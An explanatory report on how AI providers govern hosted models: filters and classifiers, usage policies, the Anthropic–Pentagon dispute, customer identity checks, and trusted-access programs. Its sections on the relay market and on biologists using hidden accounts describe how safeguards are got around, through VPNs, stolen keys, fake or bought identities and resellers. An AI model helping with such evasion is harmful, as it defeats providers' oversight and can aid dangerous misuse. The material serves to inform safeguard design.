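# How AI providers control the use of hosted models

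## What a provider controls when it hosts a model

A hosted AI model runs on servers that a company controls, and people reach it over the internet. They send text, images or files and get back the model's response. They never receive the model itself, which is a very large file of numbers called weights. Most people who use OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini use them this way.

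A provider is a company that runs a model on its servers and sells or gives access to it. Providers usually offer an app, such as ChatGPT, and an application programming interface (API) that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. An API customer is a business or developer that uses the API, often to build products for others. The end user is the person who types into one of these products or into the provider's own app.

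A company can also publish a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, ranks the options by openness. Users of Claude 4 could send it requests through an API. Users of GPT-5 could also fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) while it stayed on OpenAI's servers. Anyone could download the weights of Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1 and run the models on their own computers. At the most open end, developers also release the training data and code.

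### The path of a request

Suppose a company sells a gardening app built on a hosted model, and a user asks it why some insecticides are dangerous to people. The app adds its own instructions to the question and sends both to the provider's API, along with a secret key that identifies the company's account. Providers then handle the request in much the same way, though the order and details of the steps vary.

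The provider checks the account and can reject the request if the key is invalid, if it has suspended the account, or if the customer isn't cleared to use this model. It then applies a rate limit, which caps how many requests or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) an account may use in a given time.

An input filter checks the user's request. It is usually a classifier, a smaller automated system that scores text for a kind of harm. OpenAI uses this method to sort requests to GPT-5 by risk. The provider doesn't have to refuse a request that scores badly. Anthropic can steer the answer by adding to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company stops Claude from responding at all only in a narrow set of cases. A provider can also use a fallback, which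 sends the flagged request to a less capable model.

As another safeguard, developers train models to decline some requests. Some providers also add probes, classifiers that use very little compute and analyze the model's internal activity instead of its text. OpenAI added classifiers of this type to detect hacking when it released GPT-5.6, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

An output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it or while it appears on the screen. If OpenAI suspects a particular user, it may hold the answer back while it runs further checks, and the user sees no text if the answer fails them.

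Last, the provider keeps a log. OpenAI may store the prompt, the response and the classifiers' scores, by default for up to 30 days. Logs make abuse monitoring possible, which is the search for misuse in stored or live traffic, including patterns that no single request reveals. For example, a thousand political comments may each look harmless but together look like an influence operation. To find such patterns, Anthropic uses software to summarize individual interactions and then examines the summaries for each account.

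These measures can be grouped by when they apply. Before giving access, the provider writes its usage policy (the rules on what customers may not do with the model) and decides whom to admit. During a request, it limits, filters, steers or refuses. Afterwards, it monitors use and warns or bans customers. At any time, it can retrain the model, replace it with an earlier version, or withdraw it.

### False positives, false negatives and jailbreaks

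A classifier built to spot questions about chemical weapons might flag a gardener's question about insecticides, because some insecticides act on the nervous system in the same way as nerve agents. This would be a false positive, a harmless request that a safeguard treats as harmful. A false negative is a harmful request that the safeguard lets through, such as a request for help making a nerve agent. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get past the safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests.

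When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a good filter blocks are harmless. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 requests are harmful, and a filter catches nine of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless requests. It then blocks 9 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of the requests it blocks are harmless. A stricter setting might catch the tenth harmful request, but it would also block more harmless ones.

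Providers layer safeguards and vary their strictness. OpenAI's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% are left to classifiers and later monitoring. OpenAI has the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it rates as higher risk, so the model can answer a question from one account and refuse the same question from another. Before the release, OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security.

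### What a download takes away

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes basing the level of access to a model on its capability, lists what a host can do: monitor usage, limit the rate of use, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer loses all these controls over a downloaded copy.

| When the measure acts | On the provider's servers | On a downloaded copy |
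|---|---|---|
| Before access | Usage policy, identity checks, approval | A licence may still set rules, but the developer cannot see who breaks them |
| During a request | Rate limits, filters, fallback | Filters run only if the user wants them |
| After a request | Logs, monitoring, warnings, bans | The developer has no logs and no account to ban |
| Changes to the model | Retraining, rollback, retirement | The developer can publish a new version, but the old one keeps working |

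Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, but users who have the weights can fine-tune the refusals away without the developer's help or knowledge. Developers can also publish filters alongside the weights, which are useful to people who want them, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls these filters trivial for users to disable. As an example of a release that nobody can reverse, the paper cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

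Developers of downloadable models have only indirect evidence of how their models are used. They can watch for abuse on similar hosted systems, look at modified versions that people post publicly, and exchange warnings with other companies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends all three but acknowledges that they do not fully replace direct evidence.

A provider that hosts an open-weight model has the usual controls over its own service, but they are less effective because a user it turns away can run the same model elsewhere. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents access to many developers' models through a service called Bedrock. This may be why AWS keeps flagged traffic for OpenAI's models on Bedrock but makes an exception for gpt-oss-120b and three other open-weight ones, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

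### Structured access

Toby Shevlane, a researcher at the University of Oxford, contributed much of the theory behind hosting as a safety measure. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an arrangement in which the developer controls how users interact with an AI system. The arrangement aims to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends the harm, and to prevent users from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system.

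For the first aim, the developer needs what Shevlane calls use controls, which can be built into the software or procedural. A developer that does not want its model to give medical diagnoses could remove medicine from the training data, or it could vet its customers and turn away those who plan to offer diagnoses. The procedural approach keeps the model's medical knowledge available to everyone else, and it works far better when the developer runs the servers.

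The second aim calls for controls on modification and reproduction. The obvious control is to keep the weights secret and secure. But a user can also train a new model on the hosted model's answers, a technique known as model stealing. Query quotas make this harder. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also forbid customers from using its models' outputs to train substitutes, on the grounds that a substitute gains the original's capabilities but may lack its safeguards.

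Shevlane argues that developers cannot solve the problem by publishing a model without its dangerous parts, because there is no "sweet spot" at which a user knows enough for the good uses only. He cites DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft published without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its makers worried about offensive output. Some users found replacement code online and had a working chatbot, while the model was unusable for the rest. Developers also cannot take back published information, and recipients pass it on. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a shorter essay by Shevlane, links this to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time a technology's effects are plain it is too late to reverse them. A provider that hosts a model can still withdraw it or narrow what it does after discovering serious harm.

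His main example is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI opened to selected customers in 2020. OpenAI said it offered an API instead of the weights because it needed the revenue, few others could afford to run so large a model, and an API let it respond to misuse. Before an application went live, its developer had to pass a review. OpenAI asked how open-ended and how risky the application was, who would use it and what the developer planned to do about misuse. According to a reply on OpenAI's forum, anyone serving outputs to more than five people had to apply. OpenAI typically answered within two business days, and it sometimes refused.

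The most important factor in these reviews was how open-ended the use was. OpenAI considered keyword extraction generally safe, prohibited spam, and judged social media posts case by case. A chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably pass, but one that would discuss any topic would not.

OpenAI removed its advance approval requirement in stages. In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list but kept the reviews. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and two weeks later it stopped asking them to register applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. Within about two years, it had gone from mainly screening developers before access to mainly monitoring them afterward. It has since brought back approval for narrower groups. Under the policy in force since November 20, 2026, services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's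 models and uses in national security and law enforcement need its consent first.

Critics can object that structured access concentrates power in the companies that own the models, which also have a commercial interest in whom they admit. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the terms. That depends on such bodies taking on the job, and he acknowledged that OpenAI made the decisions itself for GPT-3. He adds that open release gives each person the freedom to use a model but no say over how others use it. This is a good point, but it does not make the companies more accountable.

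### The app, the API and the cloud

How much a provider can see depends on how a request arrives. It sees the most in its own app, where it has the account, the conversation and any files. It also controls what the app displays, and during the 2024 US election Anthropic used a banner to send people with voting questions to an authoritative source. On its own products, Anthropic also compares uploaded images with the digital fingerprints of known child abuse material. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists user reports among the company's ways of finding violations. OpenAI can also stop people from sharing particular content. When its monitoring pauses an Astra task in ChatGPT, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops.

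Through the direct API, the provider sees the text and knows which customer sent it, but not which person typed it. If one user of the gardening app keeps asking about nerve agents, the provider can trace the requests only to the gardening company. OpenAI therefore invites customers to attach a safety identifier, a scrambled code that stays the same for each end user, so that it can block one person without blocking the customer's other users. Anthropic accepts similar codes. Both companies let customers decide whether to send these codes, and a blocked person can come back under a new account unless the customer prevents it. Some customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and responses after processing them.

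The cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models that other companies developed. In many of these arrangements the cloud company is the provider, meaning it runs the servers and monitors the traffic. The contract between the two companies determines what the developer can see. Microsoft, for example, filters and monitors requests to OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud and can slow or suspend a customer's access, but OpenAI has no access to the prompts. By contrast, Microsoft says that Anthropic itself operates Claude on Azure and processes the data.

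When Claude Fable 5 arrived on Amazon Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to agree to share their prompts with Anthropic. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, complained that this reduced Bedrock to "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features", InfoQ reported. The terms changed within months. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic still requires human review as a condition of access, but AWS staff carry it out and the prompts do not go to Anthropic. Google Cloud logs all traffic to Fable 5, runs detection tools on the logs alongside Anthropic's, and requires customers to share the data with Anthropic.

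Amazon's current terms clearly benefit customers with confidential data. But under them, if someone splits a harmful project between Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, Amazon and Anthropic each hold part of the record, and neither can see all of it unless they share what they have.

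## Writing a usage policy and deciding who answers for it

Before a provider can tune a filter or ban an account, it has to decide what counts as misuse. It sets this out in its usage policy, which customers accept when they sign up.

Four large American providers all forbid the worst uses: child sexual abuse material, fraud, malicious hacking, sexual images of real people made without their consent, and attempts to get around safeguards. Their policies differ more on sex, politics, weapons and automated decisions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which the tracking site ConductAtlas dates to November 12, 2026, is the longest of the four. OpenAI's current policy took effect eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* dates from 2024, and the *Acceptable Use Policy* of SpaceXSI, the company formerly called xAI that makes the Grok chatbot, dates from 2026.

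| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content about adults | Bans all explicit content, including erotic chat | Bans sexual violence and non-consensual content | Bans pornography, with possible exceptions for art, science and education | Bans pornographic likenesses of people |
| Politics | Bans deception and voter suppression | Bans campaigning and lobbying | Bans deceptive claims about democratic processes | No specific rule |
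| Weapons | Bans work on weapons of any kind | Bans work on weapons of any kind | No separate rule, but bans help with illegal acts | Bans biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons |
| Decisions on jobs, credit or housing | A qualified person reviews them, and those affected learn that AI was used | A person reviews them | A person supervises those that harm someone's rights | Bans high-stakes automated decisions |

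The last row covers uses that most of these providers allow under conditions. For example, if a landlord uses a model to rank rental applications, Anthropic requires someone with relevant training or experience, and the power to change the ranking, to review it before the landlord acts on it. The landlord must also tell applicants that AI was involved. Anthropic waives the review for a few decisions that wholly favor the person, such as paying an insurance claim, but approving a tenant is not one of them. Under Google's narrower wording, the landlord could apparently automate acceptances but not rejections.

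Anthropic also sets conditions for using Claude to control machines that could hurt someone. If Claude controls a robot arm without a person approving each movement, someone must be able to stop the arm at any time. The equipment or a separate controller must limit the arm's speed and force, so that the limits still hold if Claude makes a mistake.

Providers mostly write one policy for the whole world and leave regional differences to local law. Anthropic tells users to follow local rules where these are stricter, but it counts anyone under 18 as a child everywhere. SpaceXSI forbids content that is illegal in the relevant jurisdiction, so whether a request violates its policy can depend on the country. Both companies forbid customers from offering their models in places they do not serve. Several of OpenAI's privacy rules, such as its bans on social scoring and on inferring employees' emotions,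 closely resemble prohibitions in the EU's AI Act, but OpenAI applies them everywhere.

### Vague rules and one-sided changes

A customer can read a usage policy closely and still not know what it allows. SpaceXSI tells users to "be a good human". Google says it may make exceptions when the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm, but does not explain how it weighs the two. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access whenever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else.

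Providers used to disclose even less about enforcement. Stanford University researchers looked at ten leading developers in 2023. All ten published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them, according to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). On its help page for the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google now outlines how it detects violations and promises to notify users when it confirms one. Google and OpenAI both accept appeals, but a customer with a borderline product still has few worked examples to go by.

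Providers can also change the rules on their own. An enterprise agreement from xAI binds the customer to xAI's policy "as it may be updated from time to time", so a product that complies when it is built can later break the rules. Anthropic offers to email people when its policy changes, and OpenAI announced its latest changes 30 days before they took effect.

The companies reply that fixed rules could not keep up with misuse. OpenAI points out that people use its systems in new ways every day, and Anthropic called its policy a "living document" in a 2025 update. They have a point, because some kinds of misuse are new. Anthropic now forbids customers to set up misleading websites for AI systems to draw answers from, for example, which few people had reason to do before chatbots became a common source of information.

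But the policies themselves have not changed very quickly. OpenAI's changelog lists nine revisions in 2021 and 2022 and only five in the nearly four years since. Google has not changed its policy since December 2024, probably because the wording is broad enough to cover most new kinds of misuse. Customers can therefore expect precise rules to change more often than vague ones.

The need for revisions also doesn't explain why customers should have no protection against them, and some customers do have it. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), permissions written into existing agreements continue to apply. This helps customers with the bargaining power to negotiate such permissions, but a small developer has to accept the revised policy.

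### How responsibility passes down

Anthropic applies its policy to everyone who sends inputs to its models, including the end users of other companies' products. But someone who uses a gardening app has usually agreed only to the app's terms, and may not know which company's model it uses. Providers therefore make the API customer responsible for its end users' compliance. An earlier version of Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2025) required customers to ensure that their end users followed its restrictions. To do this, a customer has to write the provider's rules into its own terms and act when its users break them.

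Providers give customers some duties because only the customer controls the product. Anthropic requires any chatbot that talks to the public to disclose that it is an AI, either at the start of each session or in the interface, but the customer doesn't have to mention Claude. SpaceXSI, by contrast, forbids customers to pass off its service as their own. Customers who build agents, which are models that act through tools such as web browsers, are also responsible to Anthropic for what the agents do.

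OpenAI and Anthropic let customers attach a code for each end user to requests, which makes violations easier to trace. A customer can create the code by running an account number through a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same string of characters. If 40 dangerous requests arrive from the gardening app, the provider can then tell whether they came from one person or 40, without learning anyone's name. Anthropic forbids customers from giving access to anyone it has banned, but customers can comply only if they know about the ban.

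Without these codes, a provider that finds one bad user inside a large product has cruder options. It can filter all the product's traffic more strictly, ask the customer to find the person, or slow or suspend the customer's whole account. Anthropic reserves the right to take any of these steps or end a customer's access. None of the four policies specifies how many end-user violations a customer can have before losing access. Suspension would cut off every harmless user and lose the provider revenue, so the provider has good reason to be more patient with large customers.

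### A companionship app

Suppose a small company runs an app on Claude in which adults chat with a fictional character. Anthropic does not allow erotic chat, so the character can be affectionate but not sexually explicit. The app must make clear that the character is an AI, and the company may not design it to convince people that it is human. A company that wanted sexually explicit chat could consider OpenAI, whose policy contains no general ban on sexual content for adults.

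If the company admits teenagers, it must also follow Anthropic's guidelines for products that serve minors. Developers who use OpenAI's models can start from the teen safety policies that OpenAI released in March 2026. These cover romantic roleplay among other risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026), but OpenAI doesn't present them as a guarantee of safety.

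People confide in AI companions, and a user might ask one whether to stop taking antidepressants. Anthropic treats an answer tailored to that user as medical advice, which a qualified person must review before the user receives it. A live chat can't wait for that review, so the company offering the companion would have to instruct the character to give only general information and suggest a doctor. Tips on sleep or stress need no review.

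The company and the provider would notice different violations:

- **The character claims to be human.** Anthropic could find this in the company's system prompt. But if the company leaves the AI notice off the screen, Anthropic has no view of the screen and would probably learn of it only from a complaint.
- **A user is under age.** The company knows what age the user gave and can look back over months of conversation. Anthropic sees only text, but might notice a user who mentions ninth-grade homework.
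- **A user runs a romance scam.** Someone could copy the character's messages to a stranger on a dating site and then ask for money. To both the company and Anthropic, this might look like ordinary affectionate chat. The victim sees the fraud but probably can't tell which app or model produced the words.

The end user has duties too, such as not trying to jailbreak the character. In practice the company has to enforce them, since it can close the account.

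### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The company in this example can accept Anthropic's policy or find another provider. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had enough power to demand different terms. Anthropic can tailor restrictions for government customers under its policy, and had already done so for the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the history. The Pentagon's version allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

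In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

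The Pentagon held that a private company should have no veto over lawful military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time for exceptions to its limits. He also warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a conflict, and he cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

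On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation as a supply chain risk followed in early March.

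Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits. The District Court found that the limits were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither see the Pentagon's prompts nor change or shut down a model once it was deployed. The version of Claude built for national security recorded risk scores, but the system couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't read the scores. Anthropic might therefore never have known if the Pentagon had broken the rules. In these respects the arrangement was closer to a download than to ordinary hosting.

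Two courts have ruled on the designations, under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin found on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. She also doubted that it feared sabotage, because on March 4, a day after the formal determination, Michael had written to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract.

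On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a broader procurement law from 2018. The majority opinion, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic might have no kill switch, but reasoned that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

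Anthropic kept its policy and lost the Pentagon as a customer. It told the appeals court that canceled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI's current policy also rules out mass domestic surveillance and requires human judgment over the use of force. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge. How well OpenAI's limits work, like Anthropic's, depends largely on whether the provider can see how the military uses its model.

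The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse judged a rehearing likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). If the ruling stands, any provider that insists on limits the Pentagon dislikes could also be labeled a supply chain risk, as Henderson warned in her dissent.

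## Deciding who may use the model

A provider needs some way to identify customers to enforce its usage policy, because otherwise a person it bans could open a new account the same day. Providers therefore ask customers for proof, which ranges from a working email address to a record of professional security work. Stricter checks keep out more people who would misuse the model, but they also exclude more legitimate users.

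### Checks on customers

The simplest check is a code that the provider sends to the applicant's email address or phone. Entering it takes an honest user about a minute and proves that the applicant can receive messages there. It proves little else, because anyone can create email addresses in bulk and some businesses supply foreign phone numbers for passing sign-up checks. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), a report from the identity company Okta, describes an AI video company that offered free trials. In one month, the company received more than 105,000 attempted sign-ups from 251 internet addresses, an average of about 420 per address.

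A payment card is harder to fake because a bank has usually identified the cardholder. The provider can also compare the billing address with the customer's apparent location. Requiring a card excludes people whose cards don't work abroad. The check fails when someone pays with a stolen card. Some sellers of cheap AI access pay and then dispute the charge, according to an investigation by Matt Lenhard, summarized by the software developer Willison (2026).

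Providers also refuse customers in some countries. They estimate a customer's location from the internet address, phone number and billing address. Anthropic does not serve China, and since September 2025 it has also refused any organization more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported countries, wherever that organization operates. The location check is the harshest one for honest users, because someone in an unsupported country can do nothing to qualify. But a determined user can often get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through another country. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, mentions using Claude from mainland China through Singapore without triggering an identity check. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a group in Russia that built software for attack drones gained access through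 rented servers.

Governments can impose limits of this kind too. DIGIT (2026) reported that shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, US export controls required it to keep foreign nationals from using them. The government lifted the controls within weeks. An IP address shows a customer's approximate location but not their nationality, so a provider would need to check identity documents to enforce such a rule.

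In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users to photograph a government ID, such as a passport, and take a live selfie that matches it. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* names Persona as the company that runs the check. A match proves that a living person resembles the photograph on a document that looks genuine. Honest users have to own such a document and give a private company an image of it, and Anthropic may ban accounts that fail the check. Fraudsters can generate documents and faces with AI, or pay a real person to take the check for them. The check also doesn't show who uses the account afterward.

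To verify an organization, Anthropic asks for its legal name, address and registration number, and for the ID of the person applying. These show that the organization legally exists and that a named person acts for it. Most companies have these details, but an informal group of volunteers may not be registered. The main weakness is that criminals can steal the credentials of a company that has already passed. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) states that such thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic.

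Vetting for a particular program is the strictest check. The applicant also has to show what work they do, for example with professional certificates or a past test report, and the review can take weeks. An approved employee could still misuse the access later.

### The relay market

A relay service, known in China as a transfer station, resells access to a model through pooled, fraudulent or stolen accounts. The customer changes a setting in their software to send requests to the relay instead of the provider, and pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. The relay forwards each request from a server abroad, using one of its many accounts, and returns the answer. The provider sees only the relay's account and location, so it never checks the real user.

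Qian investigated this market in May 2026. Relays usually charged one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, and some offered Claude at 10% of the official price or less. In September, Kirk reported similar discounts of 70% to 90%. The buyers in Qian's account are mostly professors, students, hobbyists and working programmers, though AI labs use relays too.

Relays can undercut the provider because they pay little for their accounts. Some register accounts in bulk to collect the $5 of free credit that Anthropic gives new API users. One service, Poison Claude, did the same with $100 credits from Amazon's cloud business, and a configuration error revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. Others split a $200 Claude subscription among several people, because the flat fee buys far more use than the same money spent on the API. Relays also buy unused quotas, exploit discounts for companies and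 universities, and send requests through other businesses' unprotected customer support chatbots.

Stolen API keys cost even less. Thieves find keys in public code, or take them with phishing and malicious software. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which attackers added an exposed key to a relay within minutes. The charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped them, and victims have little chance of recovering the money. Thieves also steal session tokens, which keep a browser logged in and let them skip the password and any second login step. In one batch of data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries, Kirk's team found thousands of unexpired tokens for AI and other technology companies.

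Part of the discount is illusory, because customers may not get the model they paid for and can't see which one is answering. Researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center audited 17 relays and found that many substituted other models. Models that relays sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical benchmark, compared with about 84% through Google's own API. Relay operators may also profit by selling logs of the conversations that pass through their servers. Several Chinese developers have described these logs as the real source of profit, although Qian could not verify how widely operators sell them. In September, Anthropic reported that Chinese AI labs buy such transcripts to train their own models, which gives the developers' claim some support.

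Identity checks have not closed the market, partly because Anthropic checks only some users and stolen keys belong to accounts that are already open. Relay operators can also buy identities. According to Qian, agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people who will complete the check in person. She bases this on informal conversations and desk research, so the scale is unclear. A similar black market formed when the Worldcoin project scanned people's irises to prove they were human, with scans from Cambodia and Kenya selling for under $30.

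The trade is also split among specialists. One business supplies phone numbers, another registers accounts, a third runs the relay, and resellers find the customers. If a provider bans a relay's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian writes that a new relay can be running within hours.

Better key security would help against theft. Unit 42 recommends keys that expire quickly, and Kirk recommends restricting each key to known internet addresses. Kirk also favors passkeys, a login method tied to a user's device. Okta has not yet seen passkeys used in any fake sign-up campaign it tracks, but it sells identity products, and fraudsters may have had no need to deal with passkeys while so many services accept weaker logins. None of these measures would stop someone from selling access to a genuine account.

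For now, an honest customer pays the full price and may have to show a passport, while a relay's customer pays a fraction of that and shows no identification. The relay's customer risks getting a worse model and having a stranger read their work.

### Biological research from hidden accounts

Qian warns that a terrorist seeking a biological weapon could use the same route as a Chinese programmer. The nearest public evidence is in Anthropic's September 2026 report, which describes five cases of working biologists who got around its regional restrictions. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its account.

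Anthropic discovered the most elaborate case in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to engineer changes in the chikungunya virus that affect how it spreads and evades immunity, and to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists. The platform sent traffic through the United States to hide their location and used a zero data retention service to hide their conversations. Its developer reached Claude through resellers and fake accounts, and used a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays. The developer returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

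Another researcher, who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, connected through a rented US server and signed up using a privacy-focused email service. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but classifiers confined the work to older, weaker models.

A third case involved a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The draft took about an hour and covered everything from the central hypothesis to the dosing. The classifiers did not block it, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing one of its genes. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen that gene's effect.

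The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mostly with medical goals. One built an atlas of venom molecules and a system for optimizing them, which could produce painkillers or paralyzing agents. The other redesigned toxins for a national research program and told Claude to describe a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vaguely in progress reports.

Anthropic's classifier mostly let the toxin research through, as the company had intended. It built the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, and the researchers were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic argues that nobody can reliably tell a user's intent from such technical requests, and so "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". Blocking work on toxins would also block new painkillers, while allowing it would help anyone who wants a poison. Anthropic concludes that providers can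 safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users, and only if they keep enough data to spot misuse.

The cases are good evidence that filters alone aren't enough, but weaker evidence that vetting would be, because vetting doesn't reveal intent either. Several of these researchers had state backing and might well have passed a check of their identity and employer. If a vetting program had turned them away, it would have been mainly because of where they worked. Anthropic itself cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science, so interviewing one of them would have revealed no intent to build weapons.

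Judging people by country or institution also catches a lot of harmless research. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Vetting does at least give the provider a named person and institution to hold responsible, which it never gets when a customer uses a relay.

### Trusted access programs

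Under trusted access, a provider offers looser safeguards or stronger models to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. For the riskiest uses, this brings back the kind of advance approval that OpenAI dropped for most developers in 2022. A provider can do this with one underlying model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 redirects risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards in Mythos 5 for a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies.

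Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Within weeks they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic says that checking and fixing the flaws is now the slow part.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners had to meet security requirements. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project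 Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Other security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. On October 6, 2026, Anthropic replaced the program's single level of access with three (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). All three include Mythos models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
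| Work it allows | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized break-in tests, writing attack tools | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and flight software |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
| Maximum approved users | No default limit for organizations | 75 | 25 |
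| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but taking longer | None |

Anthropic still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every level. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) normally requires participants to let the company retain their data. Organizations must also confirm that they replace API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026, even the lowest level rules out long-lived keys. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access for clients. A product that let outside customers prompt the model themselves would make the firm something like a relay, and Anthropic does not yet approve any such product.

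OpenAI runs a similar program called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to the security website AppSec Santa (2026), OpenAI restricted a specialized model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders on April 30, 2026. Some firms belong to both companies' programs. Escape, which sells security testing, announced that it had joined both within the same month.

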